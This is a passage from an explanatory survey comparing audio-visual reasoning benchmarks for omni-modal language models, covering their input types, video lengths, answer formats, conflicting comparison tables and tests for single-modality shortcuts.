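# How audio-visual reasoning benchmarks for multimodal language models differ in modality, video length and answer format

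## Background: what an audio-visual benchmark is made of

An audio-visual reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions about recordings with sound and pictures, used to test whether an AI model can combine the two. These benchmarks test omni-modal models, which are language models that take text, images or video, and audio as input in one system. Each kind of input is a modality. *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) names Google's Gemini models as the leading proprietary family and Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download and run, as the leading open-weight family.

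The label "audio-visual" covers very different tests. An item in one benchmark may be a ten-second clip of animals or traffic with four possible answers, while an item in another may be a two-hour video with ten possible answers. A model's accuracy means little unless the reader knows which kind of item it was tested on.

### How a model takes in a video

Before an omni-modal model processes a video, software picks a limited number of still frames from it, usually at even intervals. This step is called frame sampling. *OmniSIFT* (Ding, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes what typically follows. A visual encoder, itself a neural network, turns each frame into a series of tokens, the numerical units on which a language model operates. An audio encoder does the same for the soundtrack. Further layers, called projectors, convert both series into the format of the language model's word tokens,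 and the language model then processes pictures, sound and question text as a single sequence.

The order of the tokens keeps sound and picture aligned in time. Ding and colleagues follow the layout of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model from 2025, and group the tokens into two-second chunks, each with two frames followed by the sound from the same two seconds. A clip of *T* seconds has *T*/2 chunks, rounded up, so a 20-second clip has ten and can exceed 20,000 tokens.

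Because of that volume, models are given only a sample of a video's frames. Hu and colleagues sample one frame per second from videos of one to twelve minutes, which gives roughly 60 to 720 frames per video. *JointAVBench* (Chao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) allows open-source models 32 frames whatever the video's length, which is one every three seconds for its average clip of 97 seconds. An object that appears only between two sampled frames is missing from the model's visual input.

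Some models have no audio encoder and can receive speech only as a transcript, the text that speech recognition software produces from a soundtrack. A transcript omits music, noises and tone of voice. Many video question sets before *AVQA* supplied dialogue to models as text. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued in *AVQA* that such sets tested the understanding of plot and dialogue and left out the sound itself.

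### One item, step by step

A benchmark is made up of items. Each item is one test question with its clip, its answer options, if any, and its correct answer. For example, one record in the annotation files that Yang and colleagues released for AVQA identifies a YouTube clip and contains the question "Why do the people in the video scream?" The four options are a roller coaster, a pirate ship, a Ferris wheel and a jumping machine. The roller coaster is correct, and the three wrong options are called distractors. The record also has two labels, one for the type of question ("Why") and one for the modality that the answer requires, which can be View, Sound or Both.

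Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVideoBench*, add a written chain of reasoning to every item, with 5.68 steps on average. Each step names one modality, the piece of evidence that it supplies and the inference to draw from it. One of their published examples concerns a poster with the words "NO ONE FIGHT ALONE". The model has to give the poster's place relative to the person who deployed something called Culein-Anbar. The options are the left, back, right and front wall, and the back wall is correct. The chain has three steps:

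1. Picture: find the poster.
2. Sound: find the person who says "I deployed Culein-Anbar at the last second".
3. Picture: compare that person's position with the poster's in a view of the whole scene.

The question identifies the person only by something they did, which is mentioned in speech. A model given only the pictures could find the poster but would not know whose position is needed, while one given only the sound would have the sentence but could not see where the speaker is in the room. If a transcript replaced the sound, the model would have the words without the voice and would have to use visual cues, such as moving lips, to work out who said them.

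A model can also give the correct answer, the back wall, without any of this. Uniform random guessing on a four-option question is right 25% of the time on average, and this rate is called the chance level. The item may also contain a shortcut, a way to reach the correct answer without the evidence the question was meant to require. For example, if the poster hung at the back of the room in every shot, the pictures alone might be enough. Researchers look for shortcuts with single-input tests, which give the model only the text, only the audio or only the video. Li, Chen and colleagues used such tests to remove questions.

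### Five design choices

Benchmarks differ most obviously in modality. MMAU (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) tests sound alone, giving the model an audio clip and a written question. OmniBench (2024) combines a still image with an audio clip. Most later benchmarks use video with its soundtrack, so the model must also work out which sound belongs to which moment.

The clips can be real or synthetic. A synthetic clip is one whose sound or picture was generated, or recombined from separate recordings, for the test. A real clip is any clip that was not made for the test, so the real videos in OmniVideoBench include cartoons, and those in JointAVBench are short films with actors. Music-AVQA contains both kinds. Li, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Learning to Answer Questions in Dynamic Audio-Visual Scenarios* with 7,422 real videos of musical performances from YouTube. They also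 synthesized a fifth of the collection, because many real performances show only one or two players. Chowdhury, Nag and colleagues (2025) altered existing clips for *AVTrustBench*; in one example, a fire engine appears over the sound of sea waves and gulls.

Most papers sort audio into speech, environmental sound (engines, animals, a closing door) and music. Chao and colleagues distinguish a fourth type, vocal traits, meaning what a voice conveys apart from its words, such as emotion or the speaker's apparent age. A benchmark can include all three common types but in very unequal shares. In OmniVideoBench, for example, about three quarters of the questions concern speech.

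Duration is the length of the clip. *LVOmniBench* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes only videos longer than ten minutes, on the grounds that earlier benchmarks had mostly used short ones. Some benchmarks also record an evidence interval, the start and end times of the part of the clip that supports the answer, because duration alone does not show how much of a video matters to a question. For each question in *MMOU* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), annotators noted the earliest and latest moments of the supporting evidence.

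The last choice is the form of the answer. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks one of several options written for that question. A fixed-vocabulary answer comes from one closed list shared by all questions. Music-AVQA has a list of 42 answers, and *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) reprints typical pairs: "Is the piano louder than the violin?" has the answer "no", and a question about the leftmost instrument has the answer "violin". The format suited the systems of 2022, such as the network Li, Wei and colleagues tested, which combined audio, picture and question features to choose a word from the list and could not compose a sentence. In the open-ended format, the model writes its own answer, and a person or another model grades it. MMOU exists in both a ten-option and an open-ended version. EvaOmni keeps multiple choice but also requires the model to return evidence intervals, separately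 for sound and picture.

### The benchmarks side by side

The entries below for AVQA, Music-AVQA, AVTrustBench, MMAU, OmniVideoBench, JointAVBench, LVOmniBench, MMOU and EvaOmni come from the papers that introduced them. The exceptions are the clip lengths of AVQA and AVTrustBench and the audio types of AVTrustBench, which come from the comparison table in *OmniVideoBench*, as do the entries for DAVE and AVHBench. The entries for AV-Odyssey, OmniBench, Daily-Omni and WorldSense combine that table with the one by Goel and colleagues. Years are those of first publication, and a dash means that the comparison tables have no entry.

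| Benchmark | Year | Inputs | Real or synthetic | Audio types | Duration | Questions | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVQA | 2022 | video, audio | real | sound | 10 s | 57,335 | multiple choice, 4 options |
| Music-AVQA | 2022 | video, audio | both | music | 60 s | 45,867 | fixed vocabulary, 42 answers |
| AVTrustBench | 2025 | video, audio | both | speech, sound, music | 10 or 60 s | about 600,000 (181,000 in the test set) | multiple choice |
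| MMAU | 2024 | audio | mainly real | speech, sound, music | mean 10 s | 10,000 | multiple choice |
| DAVE | 2025 | video, audio | both | sound | up to 60 s | – | multiple choice |
| AV-Odyssey | 2024 | image, audio; some video (disputed) | real | speech, sound, music | mean 16 s | 4,555 | multiple choice |
| AVHBench (judgement tasks) | 2024 | video, audio | both | sound | 10 s | – | fixed vocabulary |
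| OmniBench | 2024 | image, audio | real | speech, sound, music | mean 9 s | 1,142 | multiple choice |
| Daily-Omni | 2025 | video, audio | real | speech, sound, music | 30–60 s | 1,197 | multiple choice |
| WorldSense | 2025 | video, audio | real | speech, sound, music | 15–656 s, mean 141 s | 3,172 | multiple choice |
| OmniVideoBench | 2025 | video, audio | real | speech, sound, music | 4–1,955 s, mean 384 s | 1,000 | multiple choice |
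| JointAVBench | 2025 | video, audio | real | speech, sound, music, vocal traits | mean 97 s | 2,853 | multiple choice, 4 options |
| LVOmniBench | 2026 | video, audio | real | speech, sound, music | 613–5,482 s, mean 2,070 s | 1,014 | multiple choice, 4 options |
| MMOU | 2026 | video, audio | real | – | 7–7,255 s, mean 578 s | 20,000 | multiple choice, 10 options, or open-ended |
| EvaOmni | 2026 | video, audio | real | – | 1–12 min | 1,027 | multiple choice plus evidence intervals |

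Benchmarks with longer videos mostly have fewer questions; MMOU is the exception. With fewer questions, accuracy scores are less precise. An accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about ±3 percentage points on 1,000 independent questions and about ±0.7 points on 20,000. The true error is probably larger, because several questions are often about the same video. LVOmniBench, for example, has 1,014 questions about 275 videos.

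### Where published tables disagree

Papers that introduce a benchmark usually include a table comparing it with others, and these tables do not always match. For example, *OmniVideoBench* and Tao and colleagues list AV-Odyssey as image plus audio, while Chao and colleagues list it as video or image, plus audio. Goel and colleagues list audio, video and image, and count 620 videos, although they also write that the benchmark focuses primarily on single images. The descriptions that include video are probably accurate, since a benchmark with 620 videos cannot consist only of still images.

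Some discrepancies occur within a single paper. The abstract of *OmniVideoBench*, which Li, Chen and colleagues repeat in the 2026 ICLR version, gives 30 minutes as the maximum video length, but the comparison table gives 1,955 seconds, or 32 minutes and 35 seconds. This looks like rounding, but the longest duration bracket in the paper's results also ends at 30 minutes, so strictly the longest video falls outside every bracket. Goel and colleagues are even less precise, describing videos that last up to several hours when their longest lasts two hours and 55 seconds.

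The tables disagree more seriously on breadth of subject. Li, Chen and colleagues mark Daily-Omni as not covering multiple domains, whereas Goel and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both class it as open-domain. The verdicts are reversed for OmniBench and AV-Odyssey, which get a tick in *OmniVideoBench* and a cross from Goel and colleagues. Li, Chen and colleagues define their column by whether the videos include diverse domains, and Tao and colleagues by whether the sources span a broad range of real-world scenarios. Neither definition sets a threshold. The ticks and crosses are judgements by researchers who list their own benchmark in the last row. The table by Chowdhury and colleagues has four columns in which only their own benchmark, AVTrustBench, gets a tick.

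There are also smaller mismatches in clip length and number. Goel and colleagues give the average length of a Daily-Omni clip as 43.7 seconds and Tao and colleagues give 42.8, a difference that hardly matters. MMAU's abstract lists 10,000 audio clips, while the table by Goel and colleagues lists 9,000, though both papers give 10,000 questions.

Yang and colleagues list 94 candidate answers for Music-AVQA, while Li, Wei and colleagues report 42. The smaller number is the safer one, because *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* also uses a vocabulary of 42. Both 2022 papers call the format open-ended because the questions don't come with their own answer options, but *OmniVideoBench* classes the dataset as classification from a fixed vocabulary. In MMOU, "open-ended" means that the model writes the answer in its own words, but in older tables the term may refer to a closed list of answers.

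## Input types: audio alone, image with audio, and video with audio

Pairing audio with a still image makes it possible to test whether a model can connect a sound with the object that made it, which audio alone cannot test. Video adds questions about timing. Each added input is also another possible source of error, which makes a low score harder to explain.

### Audio alone

In MMAU, the audio-only benchmark, Sakshi and colleagues organised the questions around 27 skills, such as working out who has which role in a conversation, noticing when a speaker's emotion changes and analysing the order of sound events. Domain experts wrote the questions and correct answers, and GPT-4 supplied additional options. The model gets no visual clues, but the wording of a question may still help it. For example, one question asks for the source of "the moo sound". In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo,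 Yang and colleagues (2026) found that eight models kept on average 65% of their MMAU accuracy when they received no sound.

In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the audio models, scored 53% on the benchmark's main test set, where guessing gives about 26%. People scored 82% on a subset of 1,000 questions. GPT-4o received no sound but scored 59% using descriptions of the clips written by another model, Qwen2-Audio. Sakshi and colleagues also analysed errors by two of the audio models. Most were perception errors, in which the model had misheard the clip. These made up 64% of errors for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 55% for Qwen2-Audio-Instruct.

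Most of the gap to human performance has since closed. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports average MMAU scores of 74.6% for the model of the same name, 77.5% for Qwen3-Omni and 80.4% for Qwen3.5-Omni. MMAU is therefore of limited use for showing where strong models still fall short of people.

Newer audio-only benchmarks use more complicated recordings. *MMAR* (2025) has 1,000 questions that need several steps of inference, and some of its clips mix speech, music and other sounds. MMAU-Pro has 5,305 items with recordings of up to ten minutes, according to *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026), and some of its questions are about where a sound is in space or about several clips at once.

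Developers of omni-modal models still run audio-only tests alongside audio-visual ones. *WeMM-Video* (2026) reports results on 18 audio-only benchmarks for a family of models built mainly for video, and *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports vision, audio and audio-visual results separately. If a model fails questions about videos, its audio-only score can help show whether it failed because it misunderstood the audio. But a high MMAU score is no evidence that the model can tell which person on screen is speaking.

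### A still image with a sound clip

*OmniBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs one image with one sound clip of at most 30 seconds. Annotators had to ensure that the correct answer required information from both. After human inspectors checked each question, the team tested it on LLaVA-1.6-34B, a model that takes images and text, with the image alone, with a transcript alone and with neither. They kept a question only if the model failed or declined to answer every time. They discarded 121 questions that they could not repair.

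Pairing an image with audio tests whether a model can recognise what is in each and combine the two. Many OmniBench questions also ask why something happened or what will happen next. About two thirds of the questions (771 of 1,142) use speech, so much of the difficulty lies in understanding words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% when given the image and a human-written transcript. Qwen2.5-Omni, the best omni-modal model given the audio itself, scored 56.1%.

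Humans scored only 63.2% on OmniBench, which Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute to time pressure and gaps in the participants' knowledge of languages and music. Faulty answers in the benchmark may be another reason. In *UNO-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of OmniBench and judged a quarter of the answers to be wrong. If that rate holds for the whole set, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 75%. This figure is rough, because the sample had at most about 230 questions and Chen and colleagues were presenting a rival benchmark.

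AV-Odyssey has more varied inputs. Of its 4,555 questions, 3,935 use still images and 620 use short videos, according to *Probing Audio-Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models through the Lens of Audio* (Gong, Feng and colleagues, 2026). This mix explains why published tables disagree about the benchmark. The most common layout, with 2,610 questions, is several images and one sound. In one example, the model receives a lion's roar and four pictures of animals. Gemini 1.5 Pro described the pictures correctly but mistook the roar for an elephant's trumpeting and chose the elephant.

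Another 1,291 questions combine one image or video with several sound clips, and the clips themselves can be the answer options. For example, a model may have to choose the music that fits a dance. With written options, a model can name the sound and look for the closest match, but with clips it has to keep several sounds apart, compare each one with the image or video, and answer with the position of the right clip. The software around the model must also accept several clips in one question. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o could not take images and sound together, so Gong and colleagues replaced one of the two with captions.

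Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on AV-Odyssey, 44.4%, followed by the open-source model AV-Reasoner with 36.4%. Most of the other models scored only slightly above the chance level of 25%. To find out why scores were low, Gong and colleagues gave GPT-4o correct written descriptions on 300 random questions. It scored 73.3% when the descriptions replaced the sound and 47.3% when they replaced the pictures, and the team concluded that hearing was the main weakness. The comparison probably overstates this, because a description can give away most of the answer, as "lion roar" does in a question about matching a roar to an animal.

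### DeafTest: can the models hear at all?

Gong and colleagues had suspected a hearing problem from the start. Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *AV-Odyssey Bench*, introduced DeafTest, a set of sound-only questions that a person with normal hearing should find trivial. It has four tasks with 100 questions each:

- Counting: how many sounds are in the clip? There are three to eight, with silence between them.
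- Loudness: which of two sounds is louder? One is at 30–60 decibels and the other at 70–100.
- Pitch: which of two sounds is higher? One is at 100–500 hertz and the other at 1,000–2,000.
- Duration: which of two sounds is longer? One lasts one to three seconds and the other four to six.

Every question has two options, so chance is 50%. None of the seven models in the 2024 version scored above 62% on loudness or 58% on pitch. The 2026 version adds two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and both got every loudness question right. The table gives the results in percent, with each model's AV-Odyssey score for comparison.

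| Model | Counting | Loudness | Pitch | Duration | DeafTest average | AV-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 91.5 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60 | 100 | 86 | 80 | 81.5 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81 | 60 | 52 | 84 | 69.3 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55 | 62 | 54 | 89 | 65.0 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 58 | 58 | 57 | 55.8 | 34.5 (captions for sound) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 49 | 55 | 51 | 51 | 51.5 | 26.8 |
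| Reka Flash | 48 | 58 | 51 | 44 | 50.3 | 26.3 |
| Reka Edge | 47 | 56 | 50 | 44 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| Reka Core | 54 | 43 | 42 | 40 | 44.8 | 26.9 |

Gong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.945 between the two averages, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The correlation is based on seven models and a point for random guessing. Their plot omits Reka Core and GPT-4o. Removing the random-guessing point hardly changes the correlation (0.94), but adding the two missing models lowers it to 0.85. Omitting GPT-4o may be justified, since it never received sound and pictures together in AV-Odyssey.

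In this small group, the models that failed DeafTest also failed AV-Odyssey. The four with DeafTest averages below 52% all scored within two points of chance on AV-Odyssey. A high DeafTest score was not enough for a high AV-Odyssey score, however. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 81.5% on DeafTest but got almost two thirds of AV-Odyssey wrong. Among the DeafTest tasks, pitch predicts AV-Odyssey scores better than counting does, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.63. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, counted worse than its predecessor but did much better on AV-Odyssey.

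Such a correlation cannot show that poor audio perception causes poor reasoning, because newer models tend to be better at both. For more direct evidence, Gong and colleagues hand-sorted 104 wrong answers by Gemini 1.5 Pro and attributed 63% to misunderstood audio and 13% to faulty reasoning. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored close to chance on pitch, so the shares may be quite different for a model that perceives audio as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro does.

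### Video with its own soundtrack

In a video with its original soundtrack, sound and picture share a timeline. AVQA was an early benchmark that used such videos of everyday scenes. Its clips are short and, as Li, Zhang and colleagues note, have few changes of scene. AVQA can therefore test whether a model links screams to a roller coaster, but it does little to test whether the model remembers a sound from an earlier scene.

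The shared timeline makes three abilities testable that a still image cannot test:

- Synchrony is whether a sound and a visible event happen together. A photograph of a hammer above a nail may go with the sound of a blow, but it contains no moment of impact to compare with the sound.
- Order covers questions such as whether a door closed before or after someone shouted. A sound clip has its own order, and a model can report it without looking at anything. A single photograph adds no second sequence of events.
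- The current speaker is the person whose lips move as the voice is heard. With a photograph of two people, a model can only guess from the voice's apparent age or sex, or from what the person says.

Li, Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of how much is lost when a single frame replaces the video. To make training data for OmniBench-style tasks, they converted existing video questions into questions about one frame and the soundtrack. They then used a vision-language model to remove questions that the image alone could answer, that were unrelated to the image or that made no sense. This left 11% of the 56,980 AVQA questions, and only 11 questions out of 42,470 from a revised version of Music-AVQA. Missing motion is one reason for these losses, but many of the questions also came from templates, some never needed the sound, and the chosen frame could miss the relevant moment.

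A still image is a cleaner test than a video of whether a model can match a sound to an object. In a video, a model may identify the source of an unfamiliar sound from whatever moves at the same time. A photograph of four instruments contains no such clue, so the model must have learned what each one sounds like. Researchers can also be sure the model received the relevant image, whereas frame sampling may skip the decisive moment of a video.

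Matching sounds to their sources and timing events are separate abilities in practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.6% on AV-Odyssey's timbre tasks, which include matching animals and singers to their sounds. It scored 23.8%, slightly below chance, on the time tasks, which include estimating when an action starts and ends. No model in the comparison reached 30% on the time tasks. AV-Odyssey's overall average does not show this difference, and because only 620 questions use video, it mostly reflects performance on still images.

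### Video benchmarks with optional audio

Some well-known video benchmarks include a soundtrack but do not require the model to use it. The usual example is Video-MME (Fu et al., 2024). Its core input is a series of frames, and researchers can add subtitles or audio. The benchmark also works for models without an audio encoder, so Chen and colleagues list it with the benchmarks for vision-language models.

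A high score on a video-with-audio benchmark is weak evidence that a model understands sound. If the frames are enough to answer a question, the model can ignore the soundtrack and still get it right. If it is given subtitles or a transcript, it can read the speech instead of listening to it. Two models with the same published score may also have received different inputs, one with sound and the other without. To measure how much the audio helps, a researcher would have to run the same model on the same questions with and without sound and compare the scores.

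*Qwen3.8-Omni* lists LVBench, a test of long-video understanding, under visual capabilities. The omni-modal Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scores 76.9% on it, and Qwen3.8-Flash, which appears in the paper only for text and vision comparisons, scores 76.6%. These scores don't indicate which model was built to process sound. Researchers can use vision-only models as a check on an audio-visual benchmark. Goel and colleagues ran three of them on MMOU to measure how well a model could do with the pictures alone.

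### Mixed inputs: does a model that hears and sees well also combine well?

Separate scores for hearing and seeing are hard to relate to performance on questions that need both, because the tests usually differ in subject and difficulty. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 60,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether a model reasons equally well across sound, vision and text. UNO-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, instead groups single-input and combined questions under one list of abilities.

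UNO-Bench has 2,480 questions with a single input and 1,250 that combine sound with images or video. More than 20 people recorded most of the speech in the combined questions specifically for the test, separately from the visuals. Chen and colleagues chose this method because sound and picture in ordinary videos often carry the same information. It makes the questions harder to answer from one input, but the separate recordings cannot be used to test whether a model matches a voice to moving lips.

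The team tested nine models and looked for a formula that would predict the combined score from the two single-input scores. They began with a sum of four parts: what sound contributes alone, what vision contributes alone, what the two contribute together, and a baseline for guessing. They dropped the first two parts because the combined questions are meant to need both inputs. They also assumed that hearing and seeing matter equally. With all scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, the fitted result for the multiple-choice questions is:

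combined score ≈ 1.0332 × (audio score × visual score)^2.1918 + 0.2422

The last number is close to the chance level of 0.25, which is what a model with no useful hearing or sight should score. Because the exponent is greater than 1, the same increase in the product of the two single-input scores raises the predicted combined score more for a strong model than for a weak one. An increase in the product from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the predicted score by 6.5 percentage points, while an increase from 0.6 to 0.7 raises it by 13.6 points. Chen and colleagues call the relation a compositional law and describe the steep part of the curve as an emergent ability.

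The table compares the formula's predictions with the measured scores for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | Audio | Visual | Combined, measured | Combined, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60.2 | 50.7 | 32.6 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.7 | 62.8 | 44.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 79.4 | 63.3 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.5 | 69.5 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.4 | 78.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 |

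The formula accounts for 97.6% of the variation in the combined scores. But its three parameters were fitted to only nine models, four of which have combined scores below 30%, so the shape of the curve depends heavily on a few strong models. Qwen3-Omni scores higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on both audio and vision but lower on the combined questions, which no formula that rises with both scores can explain. Some models apparently combine inputs better than others with similar audio and visual ability, and only combined questions can reveal this difference.

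The word "emergent" is also stronger than the data support. Single-input scores include lucky guesses, which raise the product in the formula but don't help with questions that require both hearing and sight. That alone would make the curve steeper. The assumption of equal weights is doubtful too, since most of the alternative formulas Chen and colleagues tried gave vision the greater benefit. They tested the relation only on UNO-Bench and leave open whether it holds for benchmarks with a different mix of abilities.

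## Whether questions need both sound and picture

Even when a video has sound, the frames or subtitles alone may be enough to answer a question about it. Benchmark designers can reduce this problem when they choose their videos. In *OmniVideoBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues note that the audio of news and documentary videos covers nearly everything on screen, and they limited the number they used. For EvaOmni, Hu and colleagues excluded videos with subtitles built into the picture.

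### Four kinds of question

Some questions need no clip at all, and others need both of its inputs. Three WorldSense questions that Hu and colleagues reprint, together with the poster question from OmniVideoBench, illustrate the range:

- Text alone: one question asks for the swimmer David Popovici's time at the previous 100-metre world championship. The correct option, 47.56 seconds, is a published result from 2022, so a model may know it from its training data.
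- One input: another asks where a metal roller door is relative to a woman in white. The pictures show it on her right, and the sound is no help.
- Either input: a third asks which instrument is on the right. The answer is a guzheng, a Chinese zither, and the other options are a guitar, a cello and a banjo. A model could recognise the guzheng by its shape or by its sound.
- Both inputs: in the poster question, the model has to hear who deployed Culein-Anbar and see where that person is.

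Researchers can sort questions into these groups by testing a model with only the sound, with only the picture, and with the full clip. Instead of removing the sound, they can also replace it with another clip's soundtrack. The table lists the main patterns. Every run includes the question and its options.

| Text only | Text and sound | Text and picture | All three | What the question probably needs |
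|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | right | text alone |
| wrong | right | wrong | right | sound |
| wrong | wrong | right | right | picture |
| wrong | right | right | right | either input |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | right | both inputs |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | unknown |

The last row is a problem for anyone who uses these tests as a filter. A question that the model gets wrong every time may need both inputs, but it may also be too hard, or its official answer may be wrong. A filter that deletes only the questions a model can solve from one input keeps all of these. This may be one reason Chen and colleagues found so many wrong answers in OmniBench, which used this kind of filter.

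Average scores cannot show which questions need both sound and picture. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions need only the sound and half need only the picture, with four options each. A perfect model scores 100% with both inputs. With one input, it answers half the questions correctly and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 62.5%. The score drops by 37.5 points even though no question needs both inputs, so the drop is not evidence of joint reasoning.

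### OmniVideoBench's filter

The OmniVideoBench team began with about 2,500 questions. Annotators had written them to need both sound and picture, following rules meant to keep clues out of the text, such as a limit on the length of answers. Li, Chen and colleagues then reduced the set in three stages:

1. Single-input test: Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to answer each question from one modality. The team deleted a question if the model chose the correct option and gave a plausible explanation. About 1,500 questions remained.
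2. Text-only test: DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model, tried to answer without the video. The team discarded questions that general knowledge could answer. Where the wording gave the answer away, annotators read the model's reasoning and rewrote the text. This left 1,103 questions.
3. Human review: a different group of annotators removed questions whose answers were incorrect, not unique or mismatched, leaving 1,000.

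The first stage alone removed about 40% of the questions. Some of these were probably answered by lucky guesses with convincing explanations, but such a large share suggests that even careful annotators often write questions that can be answered from one input.

The benchmark's results also include scores for the two filter models, which show how much they can still answer. On 1,000 four-option questions, random guessing gives between 22.3% and 27.7% in 95 cases out of 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 27.6% from the text alone, just inside that range. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 31.3% from the pictures alone, clearly above it, though Li, Chen and colleagues call this level near-random. Part of the excess is probably due to the rule about explanations, which kept a question in the set if the model chose the correct option for a poor reason.

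Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 41.5% with sound and picture and 31.3% without sound, where chance is 25%. For weaker models, the score with both inputs is little evidence that they combine them. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 29.3% with sound and picture, while the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 31.8% with pictures only. The main results have no audio-only run, so they do not show how many questions a model could answer from sound alone.

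### Shortcut rates in four benchmarks

Hu and colleagues tested EvaOmni and three older benchmarks with text only, sound only and pictures only. They used two models for each condition and ran each model twice. They counted a question only if all four runs were correct, to reduce the effect of luck and of one model's peculiarities.

The text-only models were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3.8-Flash. The models for sound were Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct and Audio Flamingo 3, an audio-language model from NVIDIA. The models for pictures were the same Qwen3-Omni model and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a vision-language model. The table gives the percentage of questions that all four runs answered correctly.

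| Benchmark | Text only | Sound only | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 28.4 | 25.6 | 29.4 |
| WorldSense | 14.4 | 14.2 | 15.7 |
| OmniVideoBench | 16.0 | 8.2 | 12.1 |
| EvaOmni | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

Random guessing explains little of the text-only rates for the older benchmarks. Four independent guesses on a four-option question are all correct 0.4% of the time. Models tend to repeat their answers, so a fairer comparison may be two models that each guess once and then repeat that guess. Both would be correct 6.25% of the time, still well below 14.4%.

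A model could guess the answers to two of the published examples from the text alone. A Daily-Omni question asks which sound occurred while two police officers were at target practice in an indoor shooting range, and the correct option is sustained gunfire. The question mentions both a sight and a sound, but common sense is enough to answer it. An OmniVideoBench question asks why a video evokes "a sense of peace and prosperity". Two options mention only the song or only the visuals, so a model can rule them out by assuming that the correct answer in an audio-visual test covers both. Of the other two, the correct one says that the song's meaning matches the visuals, which fits the question better than the claim that the lights and the song are beautiful.

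The older benchmarks had already undergone some checks for shortcuts. According to Hu and colleagues, the Daily-Omni team ran text-based tests and the WorldSense team ran video-based ones. Daily-Omni still has the highest text-only rate of the four benchmarks, and OmniVideoBench has a text-only rate of 16.0% despite the DeepSeek-V3.1 filter. A filter removes only the shortcuts that its model can find. Later models have more factual knowledge and reason better about the options, so they can find shortcuts that the filter missed.

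Memorisation is another possible explanation. Daily-Omni, WorldSense and OmniVideoBench first appeared in 2025 and both text-only models are from 2026, so the models may have been trained on some of the questions and answers. EvaOmni appeared in November 2026, after both models, so they cannot have memorised its published questions. The text-only test cannot distinguish a memorised answer from one guessed from the wording.

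The rates are also hard to compare across columns. On OmniVideoBench, the models answered more questions from the text alone than from the text with sound or with pictures. Extra information should not make questions harder, so the text-only models are probably stronger. The columns cannot be added together either, because a question that needs only its text can count in all three.

The columns still give a range for the share of questions that passed at least one of the three tests, from the largest of the three rates to their sum. That range is 29–83% for Daily-Omni, 16–44% for WorldSense, 16–36% for OmniVideoBench and 4–6% for EvaOmni. EvaOmni's share is the lowest however much the tests overlap, because its upper limit is below the lower limits of the other three.

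Hu and colleagues warn against treating these rates as the share of questions that are flawed. Four correct answers do not prove that the models used a shortcut, and the rates depend on which models were tested. A low rate calls for the same caution, because a stronger model might find shortcuts that these models missed.

### Are EvaOmni's rates low by construction?

EvaOmni's questions went through a similar test before release. After human reviewers checked them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct tried each one with text only, sound only and pictures only. If either model could answer reliably and give a plausible reason, the annotators revised the question and tested it again.

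Hu and colleagues then used the same two models to measure shortcuts, so one of the two models in each condition had already screened the questions. Because a question counts as a shortcut only when both models answer it correctly, screening with one of them is enough to lower the shortcut rate. This overlap explains part of EvaOmni's advantage over the other benchmarks.

The models not used in screening provide a better comparison. With text only, Qwen3.8-Flash answered 25.8% of OmniVideoBench questions correctly in both runs, but only 3.8% of EvaOmni questions. With sound only, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 13.6% on OmniVideoBench and 3.2% on EvaOmni. The screening models did better than these two on EvaOmni, with 9.7% for Gemini on text and 18.2% for Qwen3-Omni on sound. The low rates are therefore not limited to the models used in screening, although Qwen3.8-Flash comes from the same developer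 as Qwen3-Omni and may share some of its tendencies.

Both outside models scored suspiciously low, below the 6.25% chance that two independent guesses among four options would both be correct. EvaOmni's annotators built wrong options from sights and sounds in the video, and they revised questions that a model had solved. The option that looks most likely from partial evidence may therefore be wrong more often than a random guess. Refusals and badly formatted answers could also have lowered the scores.

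A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that many EvaOmni questions need both sound and picture. Hu and colleagues tested MiMo-V2.5, an open-weight omni-modal model from Xiaomi that was not used to screen the questions. It scored 30.0% with sound only, 26.8% with pictures only and 56.8% with both.

A rough correction for guessing makes these numbers easier to interpret. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its score *s* is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, where *c* is the chance level. Rearranging gives:

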